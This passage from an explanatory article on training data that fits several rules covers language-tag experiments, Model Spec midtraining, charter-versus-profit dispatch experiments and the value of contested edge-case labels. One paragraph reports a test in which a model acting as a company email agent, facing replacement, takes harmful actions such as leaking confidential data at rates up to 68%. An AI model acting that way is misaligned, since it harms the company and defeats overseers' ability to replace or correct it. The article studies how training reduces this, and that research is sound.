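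The diversity penalty in the last row works on input gradients, which measure how a network's output responds to small changes in each part of the image. Teney and colleagues train all the networks together and penalise any two whose gradients point the same way, so each network has to fit the labels through a different part of the image. In terms of the decomposition, this deliberately replaces a bias shared by all the networks with variance between them, so that at least some of them are right.

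Someone still has to pick the right network. Teney and colleagues argue that the information needed for this can't come from more examples from the same source, or from a new architecture or regulariser. It has to come from elsewhere, such as a small set of out-of-distribution examples. Their gains on real photographs were smaller. On photographs of activities in unfamiliar places, such as climbing on ice after training on rock, the best of 64 networks improved from 64.9% to 67.1%.

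### What a language model learned before

Fine-tuning data for language models often fit more than one rule, and what the model learned earlier then affects which rule it follows. Suppose each prompt names a language in a tag, and the tag in the fine-tuning data is always English. "Follow the tag" and "always answer in English" fit these data equally well. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen models that already followed the tag on data of this kind, using answers written by another model. Afterwards, the models tended to answer in English even when the tag was Spanish. When the researchers swapped the two languages, models fine-tuned only on Spanish tags still answered in English when the tag was English. The researchers found no general theory that predicted which rule a model would follow, and small changes in wording could reverse the outcome.

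In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to control which rule a model learns from ambiguous examples. Midtraining means training on ordinary documents after pretraining but before fine-tuning, and a Model Spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave. The researchers wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. In one, the reason was that a good product should be affordable, and in the other it was a liking for American things. They generated documents that discussed each spec and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on each set. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on chats that expressed the cheese preferences.

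The model trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both effects were weaker without the cheese chats. The results are averages over four training seeds. The fine-tuning labels were the same for both models, so they can't account for the difference between them. For a developer who wanted affordability, the pro-American answers would be bias that came from the documents.

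Li and colleagues also tested the method on a more serious problem, in which a model acting as a company's email agent finds out it may be replaced and has a chance to do harm, such as by leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations. Midtraining on a suitable spec and then fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% for another. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without midtraining, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

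*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines how robust such effects are. Its models assign trading ships to crews in an invented world. One set of documents describes dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew, and the other describes dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules. Two versions of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, were each trained on 190 million tokens from a different set. Each was then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required. When the two criteria later conflicted, the version trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the other version chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

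The effect of the documents also depends on the training method. In a related experiment with a Gemma model, the charter documents raised the rate of charter choices by 34% after ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of task, without written reasoning, the difference was 8% and the models mostly chose the cheaper crew. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of midtraining tend to disappear after training for reasoning. By contrast, *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that traits did carry over to new settings in Gemini 3 Flash, which was trained on the documents and then on chats that demonstrated the traits.

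### Edge cases that separate the rules

The obvious remedy is to add examples on which the rules disagree. McCoy and colleagues recommend training sets that represent more kinds of sentence structure. In the colour-and-shape model, a single blue square with the label 1 is enough to settle which rule the model learns. The weights must then satisfy two equations instead of one, and the only solution ignores colour, whatever the starting weights were, so bias and variance on blue squares both fall to zero.

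More votes would not change the training data here. Everyone already agrees on the labels for red squares and blue circles, so the majority label, the vote share and a single vote are all the same.

Baines and colleagues' results suggest that separating examples can have a large effect in a large model too. They replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with assignments in which the two criteria conflicted and the recorded answer went against what the model had read. Charter choices fell from 90% to 13% in the model that had read about the charter. In the other model, choices of the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. Most of these figures come from a single training run. The experiment also shows how much harm mislabelled separating examples could do. Asking the model about its motives would not have revealed the change, because it discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as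 before.

Examples that separate two rules resolve only the ambiguities they cover. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on assignments in which the charter and profit always favoured different crews. Seven clauses of the charter can decide which crew gets a run, but none of the training assignments depended on two of them. The models fully learned the other five. GLM-4.5-Air applied the two missing clauses 19% of the time if it had not read about the charter and 53% of the time if it had. To write edge cases, a developer therefore has to know which rules might compete.

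The edge cases need not resemble the test data. In the experiments with language tags, a mixture of English, French and German tags was enough to make the models follow a Spanish tag, because "always answer in English" no longer fitted the data. A mixture of English, British English and Scottish English tags added variety but was not enough, because the unwanted rule still fitted.

#### When the edge cases are contested

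People may well disagree about exactly the inputs where plausible rules conflict. Suppose 80% of annotators label by shape and 20% by colour. Both groups give the same labels to red squares and blue circles, so the labels in the original dataset look unanimous, but the groups split 80–20 on every blue square. The SNLI pair about the woman wearing headphones may be such a case. Annotators who take "entails" to mean "makes very likely" and those who take it to mean "guarantees" would agree on most pairs and disagree on that one.

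With labels coded as +1 and −1, the average vote on a blue square is 0.6, which is now the correct prediction. The table starts from the model with the strong colour signal, which predicts −0.8 after training from zero weights without any blue squares.

| Added to the unanimous examples | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.96 | 0 |
| Any number of extra votes on the same examples | 1.96 | 0 |
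| One contested blue square, one vote | 0 | 0.64 |
| Ten contested blue squares, one vote each | 0 | 0.064 |
| Ten contested blue squares, five votes each | 0 | 0.013 |

The votes on blue squares are as noisy as any other 80–20 votes, so they add variance, but they also remove a bias that no number of unanimous examples can remove. One vote cuts the total error by two-thirds here, but the benefit depends on how wrong the model was to begin with. If colour and shape are equally strong, the model predicts 0 for a blue square and its squared bias is only 0.36, so a single vote makes the prediction worse on average and two make it slightly better.

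Baines and colleagues came close to this situation in one variant of their experiment. They kept 80% of the assignments ambiguous and split the rest evenly between examples that favoured the charter and examples that favoured profit. Both sets of earlier documents lost most of their influence. The linear model behaves the same way, because evenly divided labels on the separating examples pull its prediction to 0 from any starting point.

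The usual practice of deleting low-agreement examples can therefore remove the evidence about which rule is right. With five votes each, a filter that keeps only unanimous examples would keep about a third of the blue squares in the 80–20 case. With a hundred votes each it would keep practically none, and the dataset would again fit more than one rule. Most contested examples probably do not help distinguish between rules, which may be why the contested tweets in Leonardelli and colleagues' study added nothing to the unanimous ones. One way to find those that do is to train several models and collect votes on the inputs where they disagree. Copies that differ only in their random seed would not reveal a shortcut they all share, so the models would have to differ by design, as Teney and colleagues' do.
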